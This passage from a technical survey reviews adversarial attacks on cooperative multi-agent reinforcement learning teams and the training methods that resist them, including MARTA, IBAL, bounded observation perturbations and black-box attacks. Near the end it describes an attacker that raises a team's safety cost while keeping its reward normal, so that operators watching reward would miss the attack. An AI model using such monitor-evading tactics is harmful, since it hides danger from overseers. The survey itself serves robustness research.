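Most of these experiments do not test any budget. Unless they state otherwise, Mguni and colleagues set the per-fault penalty $c$ to 0, and they state no other value for the main comparison. Without a penalty, the Switcher has no reason to avoid any harmful fault. Mguni and colleagues warn that this limit amounts to classic robust training and produces overcautious teams. The gains therefore support training with learned faults, but provide little evidence about the effect of penalizing the attacker for each fault.

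### Learned timing, moving faults and the untested cap

The main comparison also leaves the Switcher's contribution uncertain. The plain algorithms trained with randomly timed faults that made the agent act at random, while the MARTA teams trained with learned timing and worst-case actions. MARTA's better scores could therefore come from the timing, the actions or both. A cleaner test would keep the faulty actions the same and replace only the Switcher with random timing at the same average rate.

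Other results suggest that the Switcher does learn something about timing. In Traffic Junction, its faults clustered at intersections and at entry and exit points, where a stalled car does the most harm, and it largely ignored open road. When Mguni and colleagues raised the penalty for each fault, the Switcher caused fewer faults, as the strike rule predicts. When they raised the per-step probability of a fault, plain QMIX deteriorated quickly but QMIX with MARTA did not.

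The experiments include "simple" faults, which always affect the same agent, and "complex" ones, which can move to any agent at any step. Moving faults are probably harder to handle, because the team cannot learn to work around a known weak member, but the main table does not isolate the effect of fault type. In SimpleTag, for example, QMIX faced a fixed faulty agent with a fault probability of 0.1, while MADDPG faced moving faults with a probability of 0.4. MARTA's gain was larger with QMIX, but the difference could come from the algorithm, the type of fault or its frequency. Performance fell when teams faced a different distribution of faults from the one used in training.

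In foraging, MARTA did worse than plain QMIX when the team had two agents, but overtook it as the team grew towards four. With two agents, each fault disables half the team, and some food needs both agents. The team then has little chance to learn to recover, because recovery may be impossible. Wolfpack's training suffered in a similar way on 8m when its follow-up attacks hit half the Marines.

No reported experiment tests the hard cap. None varies $n$ or compares a cap with a per-fault penalty that leads to the same average number of faults. MARTA-B is so far an incompletely specified proposal, although the 2025 title includes "budget constraints".

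In StarCraft, it would be useful to report a fault-conditioned win rate, which counts only the battles in which a fault occurred. An ordinary win rate can hide a weakness when faults are rare. For example, if faults occur in a fifth of battles, a team that wins 95% of its undisturbed battles and 90% overall wins only 70% of the battles with a fault. The measure matters less when faults are frequent. At a fault probability of 0.1 per step, about 96% of 30-step battles contain at least one. Comparing teams by this measure also needs care when the Switcher is learned, because it chooses which battles have faults and may choose quite different situations for each team.

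Freezing the trained team and training a new attacker against it is a harder test than random faults. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) does this for connected cars that merge onto a motorway while a learned injector corrupts their observations. It tests driving without faults, with random faults, with injectors taken from the training of three different methods, and with injectors retrained against the fixed driving policies. The proposed method, OFT-MARL, maintained its performance in all of these tests. MARTA could run the same kind of test by training its Switcher and Adversary against a frozen team, with a fixed number of faults per episode.

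## Cutting the links through which agents coordinate (IBAL)

ROMANCE, Wolfpack and MARTA's worst-case attacker all force actions that should lower the team's reward. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBAL, whose attack targets the dependence between agents instead of reward. IBAL randomly divides the team into two groups, hides the groups from each other and forces actions that reveal little about what the other group is doing. It comes from the laboratory that developed Wolfpack.

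### Measuring how much two groups depend on each other

Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose two Marines each fire at enemy 1 or enemy 2 with equal probability. If they always choose the same target, one Marine's choice reveals the other's, and the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It is the same if they always choose different targets, because mutual information measures how closely the choices are linked, whether or not the link helps. If they choose independently, it is zero.

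In symbols, the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, given that $Z$ is already known, is $I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$, where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. IBAL calls the two groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ and asks how much the actions of $G_2$ reveal about the present actions and next observations of $G_1$, given the history $\boldsymbol{\tau}_t$. This quantity splits exactly into two parts:

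$$I(o^{G_1}_{t+1}, a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}_t) = \underbrace{I(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\, a^{G_2}_t \mid a^{G_1}_t, \boldsymbol{\tau}_t)}_{\text{observation part}} + \underbrace{I(a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}_t)}_{\text{action part}}.$$

The observation part is large when $G_2$'s moves change what $G_1$ sees, for instance by bringing units into view. The action part is large when the two groups' simultaneous actions are closely matched. IBAL reduces the observation part by masking observations and the action part by forcing actions.

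*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had earlier used the same measure to increase cooperation. It gave agents extra reward for influencing each other's actions, which raises the mutual information between those actions and leads to more coordinated behaviour.

### Hiding teammates and forcing uninformative actions

A training episode runs as follows:

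1. The attacker draws a group size $k$ between 0 and $K$ and picks $k$ agents at random to form $G_1$. The others form $G_2$, and the division lasts for the whole episode.
2. At every step, it sets to zero the $L$ entries in each $G_1$ agent's observation that reveal the most about $G_2$. In practice it also hides $G_1$ from $G_2$.
3. The agents choose their actions from these masked observations.
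4. With probability $P_{act}$, the attacker makes the agents in $G_1$ execute the actions that carry the least information about those of $G_2$. The agents in $G_2$ act as they chose.

QMIX then updates the team as usual.

To find the most revealing entries, a neural network learns to predict an agent's next observation from the history, the agent's own action and one teammate's action. An entry scores highly if the network predicts it much better from the teammate's real action than from an action taken at an unrelated moment. The attacker reuses these scores for any division of the team by adding up each entry's scores for the teammates in $G_2$.

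Adding up scores for individual teammates misses effects that depend on two of them together. Suppose an enemy turns away only when exactly one of two Marines fires, and each fires half the time. Neither Marine's action alone helps predict the enemy's move, but the two together determine it, so both scores are zero. Lee, Kang and colleagues measured the part that their sum leaves out and found it close to zero, but only on the two smallest maps, 3m and 3s_vs_3z. Their proof that the sum helps to bound the true quantity assumes that knowing more can never raise mutual information. The two Marines are a counterexample, since one Marine's action becomes informative once the other's is known.

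In StarCraft, the mask is simple. On the 8m map, an observation has 80 entries, including five for each of the seven teammates. When a single Marine forms $G_1$, the attacker masks 5 × 7 = 35 entries, and in the example Lee, Kang and colleagues show, the highest-scoring entries were the ones that describe teammates. On the other five maps, the number of entries masked per teammate is equal to the number that describe a teammate, or one less. A designer who knows the observation layout could write nearly the same mask by hand, so the estimate should matter most in tasks where nobody knows which entries describe which agents.

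To choose the forced actions, the attacker uses a second network that predicts what $G_2$ will do, with and without knowledge of what $G_1$ does. For each victim, the attacker tries the available actions and selects the one that changes the prediction least.

This rule is harder to justify from the formula. Agents in a Dec-POMDP act simultaneously, each from its own history. Once all the histories are known, one group's actions give no further information about the other's, so the exact action part is zero for every team. Any differences the attacker finds must come from information in the histories that the network has failed to extract. The rule may still pick harmful actions, but only battle results can show that it does.

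### Four limits, but none on the total

The first limit is the maximum group size $K$, which is never more than half the team. $K$ is 1 on 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, and 4 on 8m, 1c3s5z and MMM. The second limit is the mask size $L$, and the third is the attack probability $P_{act}$, which the algorithm draws uniformly between $1/K$ and a ceiling $P^{max}_{act}$.

The fourth limit is a schedule for that ceiling. Whenever the team's average success rate is at least 80%, the algorithm multiplies the ceiling by 1.1, up to a maximum of 1. A ceiling that starts at ¼ would reach 1 after 15 such increases. The ceiling never comes down, even if the team starts losing. On the three maps where $K = 1$, the range already begins at 1, so the schedule has no effect and the victim's actions are forced at every step.

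The team still trains on some episodes without an attack, because the group size $k$ can be 0. These should make up half of the training episodes when $K = 1$ and a fifth when $K = 4$. The tests evidently left them out, since plain QMIX lost every battle on 3m under this attack.

None of the four limits caps the number of forced actions in an episode. In tests, the attack probability stays at $1/K$. On 3m, one Marine's action is therefore forced at every step, giving 30 forced actions in a 30-step battle. On 8m, with four Marines in $G_1$, an average of one action is forced per step, so the expected total over 30 steps is also 30, and the maximum is 120. In Lee and colleagues' tests on 8m, EGA could force four actions and Wolfpack ten. IBAL's masking also continues throughout the battle.

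IBAL does not limit the total number of attacks, so it does not need ROMANCE's counter of remaining attacks. It also cannot learn when an attack would do the most damage. The timing of its forced actions is random or, when $K = 1$, constant.

### Why the lowest value can be a poor target

Lee, Kang and colleagues abandon value-minimising attacks because the action with the lowest QMIX value may not be the worst one, as the back-and-forth movement on 8m and MMM suggested. A Marine moving back and forth can still draw enemy fire, but one that retreats, as under IBAL's attack, contributes nothing.

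The trouble comes from QMIX's rule that raising an agent's value must never lower the team value. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) shows how this rule affects a game in which two agents each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match. The table gives the true reward, then an estimate that fits it as closely as the rule allows.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
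| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1, estimated as 1 | 0, estimated as ⅓ |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, estimated as ⅓ | 1, estimated as ⅓ |

The estimate is exact for the joint action that the team would choose, A and A. The other three joint actions share one estimate, although B and B is as good as the team's choice and the other two are worthless. This would mislead an attacker with two victims, because each agent's lowest-valued action is B. A value-minimising attack therefore forces both to play B, and the team earns its full reward.

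This example assumes that QMIX weighs every joint action equally. In real training, rarely taken actions get less weight, as Rashid and colleagues note, so QMIX's estimates for them should be even less accurate.

*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the laboratory behind IBAL, makes the same criticism of QMIX in ordinary training. But the criticism applies to only one way of estimating value. *Weighted QMIX* trains a second, unrestricted value function alongside the usual one. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops QMIX's restriction and reports higher win rates than QMIX on 3s_vs_5z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. An attacker could use estimates like these to look for the worst action. IBAL's experiments include no such attacker, so they don't show whether value is a poor target for attacks in general or only when QMIX estimates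 it.

Reducing the influence between agents does not always do the most damage, either. Two robots working on separate jobs have no mutual information to remove, so an attack on their links would do little. In other tasks, the most harmful agent is one with a lot of influence. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains a hostile agent to maximise its effect on its teammates and steer them towards bad joint actions. The method also starts from mutual information, but keeps only the part that reflects the attacker's effect on its victims, because the attacker could otherwise score well by adapting to what they were going to do anyway. IBAL prepares a team for a partner that drops out of contact, and this may be of little help against a partner that misleads the team.

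### Each method under the others' attacks

Lee, Kang and colleagues trained every team for ten million steps, starting from a plain QMIX team, with five runs per method. The table gives average win rates, in per cent, over the same six maps as before.

| Team | No attack | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 97 | 68 | 40 | 6 |
| ROMANCE | 98 | 89 | 64 | 14 |
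| WALL | 98 | 92 | 92 | 14 |
| IBAL | 99 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

Teams trained against value-minimising attacks perform poorly under the interaction-breaking attack. On 3m, ROMANCE won 1% of its battles and WALL won none, while IBAL won 78.3%. On MMM, ROMANCE won 4.2%, WALL 13.5% and IBAL 88.7%. ROMANCE's best result was 39.2%, on 3s_vs_3z.

Training carries over much better in the other direction. IBAL beat ROMANCE under EGA, ROMANCE's own kind of attack, on all six maps, though by only half a percentage point on 3m. Under Wolfpack, WALL clearly beat IBAL on four maps, including 3m (83.3% against 70.1%) and MMM (95.6% against 84.4%). On those two maps, IBAL still did far better than ROMANCE, which won 41.0% and 57.2% respectively.

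The right-hand column is only weak evidence that breaking links is a more efficient attack, because the attacks differ greatly in volume. Lee, Kang and colleagues do not state the budgets for EGA and Wolfpack. Plain QMIX's averages of 68% and 40% nearly match the 70% and 39% in the earlier Wolfpack experiments, which suggests similar budgets of four or eight attacked steps. If so, IBAL's attacker forced several times as many actions and blinded the team as well. A fairer test would keep the mask and attack frequency the same and change only the rule for choosing the forced action.

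The unequal volume matters less for judging the IBAL team. The team held up against two attacks that were not used in its training, and it lost no performance when there was no attack.

The attack also works on teams that have no agent values to minimise. Under the interaction-breaking attack on 8m, MAPPO, a common algorithm that trains policies directly, won 4.7% of battles alone and 95.0% when combined with IBAL. On SMACv2, which randomises battles, IBAL raised the win rate of a five-unit Terran team from 10.9% to 48.8% under attack and from 60.9% to 78.1% without one. In Level-Based Foraging with ten agents, IBAL raised success under attack from 56% to 95%. These comparisons did not include ROMANCE or WALL.

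### Disabled and weakened units

A test with disabled units is closer to neutral because it doesn't use any method's attack. One or two units, chosen at random, do nothing. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Map | Units disabled | Plain QMIX | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 5.2 | 55.4 | 37.5 | 93.5 |
| 2s3z | 1 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 81.7 |
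| 8m | 1 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 87.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| MMM | 1 | 51.0 | 71.9 | 77.1 | 92.7 |
| 1c3s5z | 2 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 71.0 |
| MMM | 2 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 27.1 | 58.1 |

No method wins on the four smaller maps when two units are disabled. IBAL leads in every other case, by more than 60 points on 2s3z and 8m. These are the most useful results in the paper, because a broken teammate is a likely fault in practice and ROMANCE and WALL offer little protection against it. Both train against brief disturbances, after which the attacked unit rejoins the fight, so their teams get little practice at winning without that unit.

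IBAL's teams do get that practice, because on the maps where $K = 1$, half of the training episodes contain one unit that its teammates cannot see and that the attacker controls throughout. The team is then almost one unit short. Lee, Kang and colleagues also chose $K$ and $L$ partly using the disabled-unit test on 2s3z and 8m, while the other methods kept standard or published settings. This favours IBAL on those two maps, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of 60 points.

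Recorded battles show the team reorganising. With one Marine disabled on 8m, the weaker units fell back, a healthier one held the front, and the survivors concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time. When the attack drove the Medivac away on MMM, injured units went to it for healing and then returned to the fight.

A third kind of test reduces the starting health of the team's units. On 8m, IBAL won 92.3% of battles after a 10% cut, 89.8% after 15% and 20.0% after 20%. WALL won 66.7%, 70.8% and 1.7%. The sudden drop at 20% probably comes from the number of shots needed to kill a Marine. A Marine has 45 health and loses 6 to each shot from another Marine, so it normally dies on the eighth shot. It dies on the seventh after a cut of 10% or 15%, and on the sixth after 20%, so the two milder tests are almost the same on this map. On MMM, where the armies are mixed, IBAL won 86.7% of battles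 after a 20% cut, slightly more than WALL's 82.3%.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Lee, Kang and colleagues retrained IBAL on 8m with parts of the attack removed and tested the teams with one unit disabled. Leaving out either the masking or the forced actions reduced performance substantially. Masking random entries, or fixing the attack probability at $1/K$, reduced it less, and both versions still outperformed plain QMIX.

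They also compared ways of corrupting the selected entries. On 8m, setting them to zero gave a win rate of 88.4%, adding random (Gaussian) noise gave 78.1%, and adding noise along the gradient that lowers the agent's value gave 38.5%. They attribute this to noise leaving some information about teammates in place, so the team can keep relying on it. On MMM, zeroing again gave the highest win rate (88.7%), but gradient-based noise (77.6%) did better than random noise (71.9%), whose results varied widely between runs.

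The paper describes this comparison as another test with one unit disabled. However, 88.4% and 88.7% are IBAL's scores under the interaction-breaking attack in the main results. Its scores there with one unit disabled are 87.0% and 92.7%. If the comparison used the attack, zeroing had an advantage because it matched the test conditions.

As in Wolfpack's training, attacking too many agents hurt performance. Setting $K = 0$ removes the attack and leaves plain QMIX. On 2s3z, which has five units, $K = 1$ worked best, while on 8m performance remained stable up to $K = 4$. Because the minimum attack probability is set to $1/K$, actions are normally forced less often when the group is larger, which may partly explain why performance on 8m held up with four agents under attack.

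The best mask sizes, eight entries per teammate on 2s3z and five on 8m, equal the number of entries that describe a teammate on each map. A smaller mask leaves teammates partly visible, while a larger one also hides other things, such as enemies, so the team has too little information to learn a good response.

### Costs

Lee, Kang and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of IBAL. It adds settings that designers must tune for each task, chiefly $K$ and $L$, though the researchers found performance "not overly sensitive" within the ranges they recommend. Estimating mutual information also takes extra computation. Ten million training steps with IBAL averaged 55 hours 42 minutes on one graphics card, 18% longer than with plain QMIX. ROMANCE and WALL, which must also train attackers or a planner, each needed about 100 hours.

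## Bounded changes to what agents observe and tell each other

IBAL blanks out the parts of an observation that describe teammates. Other attackers may alter every entry of an observation or message, but only slightly. The agents still choose their own actions, so these attackers can do harm only by misleading them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the problem for a single agent that acts on a false observation while the environment's next state still depends on the true state. They limit the attacker to a fixed set of false observations for each true one, because an unlimited attacker could show the agent the same meaningless picture at every step. Zhou and Liu (2023) report in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Lin and colleagues' 2020 attack on cooperative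 teams in SMAC disturbed the observations of one fixed agent.

### A limit on size and a limit on agents

Suppose agent $i$ should see $o_i$ but receives $o_i + \delta_i$. The two budgets are

$$\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every agent } i, \qquad \delta_i = 0 \text{ for all but } m \text{ agents.}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single entry, so $\varepsilon$ limits how much each entry can change. The budget $m$ limits how many agents receive false observations. Neither budget limits the number of attacked steps.

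How much an attacker gains from attacking more agents depends on $\varepsilon$. On the 8m map, for example, an observation has 80 entries. Suppose an agent prefers one action to the next best by a margin of 1, and changing any entry by 0.1 can reduce that margin by 0.02. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the attacker can reduce the margin by at most 80 × 0.01 = 0.8, so it cannot change the action. If all the agents have the same margin, attacking more of them achieves nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it can reduce the margin by 1.6, which is enough to change up to $m$ actions at every step. Over a 30-step battle with $m = 2$, it can change up to 60 actions, compared with the five that ROMANCE's attackers could force on this map.

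The example also shows why random noise is a weak attack. If each entry moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically shifts by only 0.02 × √80, or about 0.18. An attacker that knows the right direction for each entry shifts it about nine times as far. Real networks respond less simply, but the same reasoning applies to small changes.

Besides the number $m$, an attack budget must specify whether the victims stay the same. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* picks a random subset of agents to compromise. Zhou and Liu change the victims at every step, so an attacker with $m = 2$ may disturb the whole team over a battle.

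### Two ways to find a harmful change

A gradient-based attack uses the agent's own network to find small changes to the observation that would make the agent choose a different action. It may take one large step or several smaller ones. It needs no training, but it needs access to the network. It is designed only to change one agent's current action, so the new action may be just as good as the old one.

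An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can learn over many episodes which of the agents' mistakes lose battles. *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes two designs. In one, the attacker's network outputs the false observation directly. In the other, a learned "director" selects the direction in which to push the agents' behaviour, and a gradient step finds an observation that does so.

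Zhou and Liu compared these attacks on trained QMIX teams with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They also tested their own attack, RTCA, which searches at each step for the most damaging victims and actions. The table gives win rates in per cent. Without an attack, the teams won between 90% and 97%.

| Map | Victims per step | Random noise | Gradient | Learned directly | Director and gradient | RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
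| 8m | 1 | 100 | 90 | 97 | 77 | 84 |
| 8m | 2 | 90 | 42 | 100 | 52 | 29 |
| 2s3z | 1 | 100 | 65 | 97 | 87 | 52 |
| 2s3z | 2 | 94 | 13 | 93 | 10 | 10 |
| 3s5z | 1 | 94 | 65 | 84 | 65 | 32 |
| 3s5z | 2 | 94 | 13 | 81 | 10 | 0 |
| 3s6z | 1 | 90 | 61 | 94 | 48 | 35 |
| 3s6z | 2 | 90 | 6 | 74 | 16 | 6 |

Each figure is based on only 32 battles, so differences of a few points mean little. Misleading a second agent has a much larger effect. On 3s5z, the gradient attack left the team with a 65% win rate when it misled one agent and 13% when it misled two.

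The attacker that learned to write false observations directly was hardly better than noise on most maps. Zhou and Liu attribute this to the number of values it must choose, one for every entry of every agent's observation. It was also trained with the whole team as victims but tested with only one or two. This mismatch cannot fully explain the poor result, because the director was trained and tested the same way and did far more damage. The director still did not reliably beat the plain gradient attack.

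RTCA's results also bear on IBAL's claim that QMIX's values are a poor guide to the worst action. Zhou and Liu trained a separate value function for their attacker on the finished team's play, including exploratory actions, because the team's own function assumes that everyone acts well. On 2s3z with one victim, a VDN team won 87% of games against an attacker using the team's own values and 52% against one using the new function. Against QMIX teams, the two functions gave similar results overall. A better estimate of value can therefore make an attack much stronger, but the gain depends on the team's training method.

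### Steadier choices on a small grid

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that a policy with the highest worst-case expected value exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Such a policy is hard to find in large tasks, so practical defences train networks against approximate attacks. A common approach penalises the network for changing its choice of action when its observation changes slightly. Zhou and Liu's *RoMFAC* (2022) uses such a penalty for teams, comparing the actions taken on clean and attacked states.

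*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) applies the idea to four agents that must reach their goals on an 8×8 grid without colliding. Each agent sees a 5×5 window with three layers, which show obstacles, other agents and a hint of the goal's direction. All four use the same network, so they share its weaknesses, and one agent's wrong turn can block the others. The attacker may alter all four observations at every step, so $m$ equals the team size.

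Ahmed's Adv-PPO modifies PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, by adding attacked observations to 30% of the training data. It computes the attacks against a frozen copy of the original network. In early experiments, the source of the attacks instead changed along with the team, and the policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.

Adv-PPO also adds two terms to the training loss. The consistency penalty is

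$$R_{SA} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.15} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The method finds the permitted change that most alters the agent's action probabilities and penalises the divergence between the original and altered probabilities. Suppose an agent moves up with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. An attack that shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of about 0.23, and one that shifts them to 0.3 and 0.7 gives about 0.79. The penalty therefore applies even when the agent's preferred action stays the same, as in the first case, which encourages a safety margin.

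The smoothness term has the same form but replaces the worst change with a random change of up to 0.08 per entry. It takes less computation, and it discourages sensitivity to ordinary noise as well as to attacks.

An agent that ignored its observations would incur no penalty under either term, but it would never find its goal. Ahmed therefore leaves the consistency penalty out for the first 5% of training and phases it in over the next 15%, so that the agents learn the task first. He keeps the version of the network that performs best under attack in a separate set of trials, rather than the one with the highest clean reward.

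The main test covers two kinds of gradient attack and three kinds of sensor noise at several strengths, for a total of 21 settings. The last two columns of the table come from a separate, more thorough test, which repeats a ten-step gradient attack from five random starting points and reports the lowest result. All figures are percentages of agents that reached their goals.

| Team | No attack | Mean of 21 settings | Worst of 21 | Repeated attack, ε = 0.20 | Repeated attack, ε = 0.30 |
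|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Adv-PPO with a further term | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

Adv-PPO raised the worst score from 2.5% to 59.2% with no loss of clean performance. Each setting has 30 episodes with four agents, so the number of agents that reached their goals rose from 3 to 71 out of 120.

The size of the gain depends heavily on that one score of 2.5%. Ahmed attributes it to a single gradient step at $\varepsilon = 0.20$, yet the ten-step attack of the same size left the same team with 72.5%. This is surprising because more steps usually find a more damaging change. The lowest score may instead come from one of the noise tests. The two teams' worst scores may also come from different settings. When both teams face the same attack, Adv-PPO's gain is still clear, at about 7 points for $\varepsilon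 = 0.20$ and 26 for $\varepsilon = 0.30$.

The grid also makes it unusually easy to be robust without losing performance. Every true entry is 0 or 1, so if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, an altered entry stays closer to its true value than to the other one. Rounding the observation would therefore undo the attack, though Ahmed deliberately adds no filter in front of the network. Since such an attack can never make two different situations look the same to the agents, a robust team doesn't have to play worse. In StarCraft, where observations include health and distance, a small change can make two situations that call for different actions look identical, and some loss may then be unavoidable. Ahmed gives a phantom wall as a motivating example, but that changes an entry from 0 to 1, far more than these values of $\varepsilon$ allow.

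The extra term in the bottom row rewards the network for keeping the same preferred action under random noise, a method borrowed from work on certified robustness. Three training runs with this term had worst scores of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. All three started from the same Adv-PPO network, and Ahmed trained PPO and Adv-PPO only once each, so the variation between full training runs is unknown. He also warns that stronger attacks might lower the scores and that larger grids and teams remain untested.

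### A random attacker against overfitting

Teams can also overfit to one pattern of false observations. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single attacker that makes random choices, whereas ROMANCE keeps many attackers to prevent overfitting.

Their method, ATSA, has a director that chooses how to distort the agents' policies and a generator that produces false observations to bring the distortion about. The director lowers the team's reward while keeping its own choices as unpredictable as possible. In the usual form of such an objective, it maximises

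$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-r_t + \alpha\, H(v(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, $v$ is the director's policy, $H$ is its entropy and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness counts.

Suppose two distortions would reduce the team's return by 1.0 and 0.9. An attacker without the entropy term always picks the more harmful one, so the team never practises against the other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the director picks them with probabilities of about 73% and 27%. The team then practises against both, and the average reduction falls only from 1.0 to 0.97. But a third distortion that reduces the return by 0.5 would be picked less than 1% of the time, so the entropy term adds variety only among attacks that are nearly as harmful as the most harmful one.

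ROMANCE's penalty for frequent attacks has the same mathematical form as ATSA's entropy term, but the penalty pushes the attacker towards waiting, whereas the entropy term pushes the director towards choosing all its options equally often.

The director may advise a distortion that no change within the budget $\varepsilon$ can produce. An additional loss measures the difference between the advised distortion and the one that occurred. The attacker also trains alongside the team. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier methods for not using prior information about the policy they attack.

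Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum and leads to the optimal attacker. If the optimum includes the entropy bonus, as in the example, this attacker trades a little damage for variety. Like ROMANCE's theorems, the result doesn't establish that the team reaches its own best policy. They report that in StarCraft and driving tasks, ATSA withstood several kinds of perturbation better than earlier methods and maintained its performance without perturbation.

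### Attackers that know little about the team

The gradient attacks described so far require access to the team's network. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much protection a team gains by keeping its network secret. They study an attacker that can read and alter observations, and a blind one that can only alter them. Neither has access to the agents' actions, rewards or networks, or to the training environment.

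Both attacks are meant to give the agents conflicting views of the world. In StarCraft, for instance, a team does well by concentrating its fire on the weakest enemy, but if each agent sees a different enemy as the weakest, the team spreads its fire.

Andam and colleagues tested two attackers, one that reads the agents' observations and one that is blind, on 22 tasks in foraging, warehouse work and StarCraft. They compared both with a better-informed attacker that also watches the agents' actions and trains a copy of their policy. In six of the ten foraging tasks, one of the two did at least as much harm as the better-informed attacker. On two StarCraft maps, the attacker that reads observations came close to one with full access to the network. It needed observations from only 1,000 steps, and more data did not consistently help. The blind attacker did well in foraging and in the warehouse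 but had trouble beating random noise on three of the six StarCraft maps. Keeping the policy secret therefore seems to offer little protection once an attacker can read the agents' observations.

An attack's strength also depended on how many agents it targeted and which ones. The reading attacker stayed strong when it could alter at least half of the team's observations. Andam and colleagues applied the blind perturbations to the agents whose observations were easiest to predict from their teammates'. Compared with picking agents at random, this reduced the return by a further 11.5% of its clean value on average in foraging, and by a little over 6% in the warehouse and in StarCraft. The extra loss was almost 58% in one foraging task, but in a few settings the selection made the attack slightly weaker.

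They also measured delay, which can go undetected in a win rate or success rate. In one foraging task on an 8×8 grid, episodes became 6% longer at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 52% longer at 0.2 and about 285% longer at 0.75. In another task, the attack at 0.1 made episodes 6% shorter. Very small changes often have little effect, as in the example with the action margin.

### Unsafe behaviour behind a normal reward

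Some teams must maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as a measure of dangerous movements, below a threshold. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies an attacker that tries to raise this cost without lowering the reward, because a drop in reward might alert operators. The attacker has full access to the agents' networks and plans false observations for all $m$ victims together, accounting for the other agents' attempts to compensate.

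The paper proves an upper limit on how much such an attack can add to the expected safety cost:

$$2m^2\varepsilon\, L\, c\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L$ measures how sharply the agents' policies respond to their observations, $c$ limits one agent's influence on the safety cost, and $p$ is the highest probability of moving from the current state to an unsafe one. Doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles this bound, and doubling $m$ quadruples it. A second bound, for a whole episode under continuous attack, has an extra term that grows with $m^3\varepsilon^2$.

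An upper limit doesn't determine how fast the actual damage grows. The table shows average safety costs for teams of six agents that control robotic hands. The teams were trained with four safe-learning algorithms and attacked with the version that directly targets safety cost, at $\varepsilon = 0.06$.

| Training algorithm | No attack | 1 victim | 2 victims | 3 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
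| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

With WCMASAC, three victims added about three times as much cost as one, and with MACPO less than twice as much. If the added cost grew with the square of $m$, they would have added nine times as much. The costs vary widely between episodes, but these results show no sign of quadratic growth. The bound is probably loose in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the fraction in the brackets alone equals 99.

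In all twelve attacked cases, the average reward was slightly higher than without an attack. A monitor that tracked only the reward would have missed the attacks, so the paper recommends also comparing predicted and observed safety costs. But much of the danger to the MACPO team came from its sensitivity to any disturbance. Random noise on three agents raised its safety cost to 128.8, almost as much as the planned attack did. The noise also lowered the reward from 526 to 497, so it would have been easier to detect than the attack.

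With two or three victims, the attacks did the most harm at a perturbation budget of about $\varepsilon = 0.06$ and less at some larger values. A larger budget cannot make the true worst case milder, so the attack must have failed to find the most harmful perturbations at those larger values. In a six-agent running task, attacking more agents raised the safety cost for all four algorithms. On this evidence, adding victims increases the harm more reliably than raising $\varepsilon$ does, at least once $\varepsilon$ is large enough to change actions.

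### When to attack, whom, and which message

An attacker can also alter the messages agents send each other. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies attacks that change the messages received by one agent at a time. Budgets limit the size of the change to a message, the number of messages changed per step and the share of steps attacked. The attacker knows the team's networks and chooses when to attack, which agent to target and which messages to change.

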